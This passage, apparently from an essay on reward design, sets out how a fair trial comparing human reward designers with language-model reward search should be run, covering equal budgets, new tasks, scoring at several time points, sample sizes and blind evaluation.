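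Ratner and colleagues tested only human designers, so their results provide no evidence about machine designers. Their participants were also crowd workers, and a planner computed the robot's behaviour without the long and noisy training of reinforcement learning. But the same people needed about half as much time with a better procedure, so the human baseline depends on the procedure people are given. A trial that gave human designers only a text editor, while giving the search a carefully prepared report on every reward term, would underrate the people.

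A fair comparison would start by giving the human designer and the language model the same written instruction, environment code, learning algorithm and training reports. The tasks should be new, because the model's training data may include descriptions of old ones. Ma and colleagues could argue that their benchmarks were new to GPT-4 because they appeared around or after September 2021, when its training data ended, but this argument doesn't apply to newer models trained on later data.

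The person and the machine should train the same number of policies and have the same number of hours, but one limit will usually be reached before the other. A language model can write 16 rewards in minutes, while a person who spends 15 minutes on each reward needs 20 hours to write 80. A two-hour limit would favour the machine, and a limit of ten policies would favour a person who thinks carefully about each one.

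The solution is to score the human designers and the automated search repeatedly as they work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, does this in RE-Bench, which scores people and AI agents on machine-learning research tasks at several time budgets. For reward design, researchers could save each side's best reward function after two, eight and 32 hours, and after ten, 40 and 80 trained policies. The search might lead at two hours and the people at 32, and a single deadline would show only one of these results.

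The trial also needs several people and several searches. Researchers should compare the average designer with the average search, or the best of ten with the best of ten, but never a typical person with the best search. If success rates vary between designers and between searches with a standard deviation of 0.15, a trial with ten of each can only detect a difference of more than about 0.13. At 80 policies each, the designers and searches would train 1,600 policies per task. If the policies took no longer to train than Eureka's did, this would take less than 20 days on one machine with eight A100s.

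At the end, the researchers would retrain every submitted reward with new random seeds, so that neither side would benefit from a lucky run. They would also train policies with a different algorithm and with altered physics, neither of which either side had seen. Many of Booth and colleagues' gridworld experts overfitted their rewards, and a search could make the same mistake. People who do not know which side produced each policy would then watch the videos and judge how well the robot followed the instruction.

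The researchers would record every version of every reward, with its score and the time spent on it. Existing comparisons lack such a record. It would show which designers and searches had stopped improving, and the researchers could then test small variations of their rewards to check whether each design had reached a local optimum.

None of the comparisons discussed so far meets these conditions. Booth and colleagues recorded people's attempts but did not compare them with a machine's, and BIRD equalised budgets only between machine methods. The Gran Turismo study used a carefully tuned human reward, GT Sophy's, but did not equalise human and machine effort. The easiest place to begin would be the hungry-thirsty gridworld, because Booth and colleagues have released the rewards that their 30 experts tried. Researchers would only have to run the machine's half of the trial, in which they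 could give a language model the same four numbers to set, the same training tools and the same 55 minutes.
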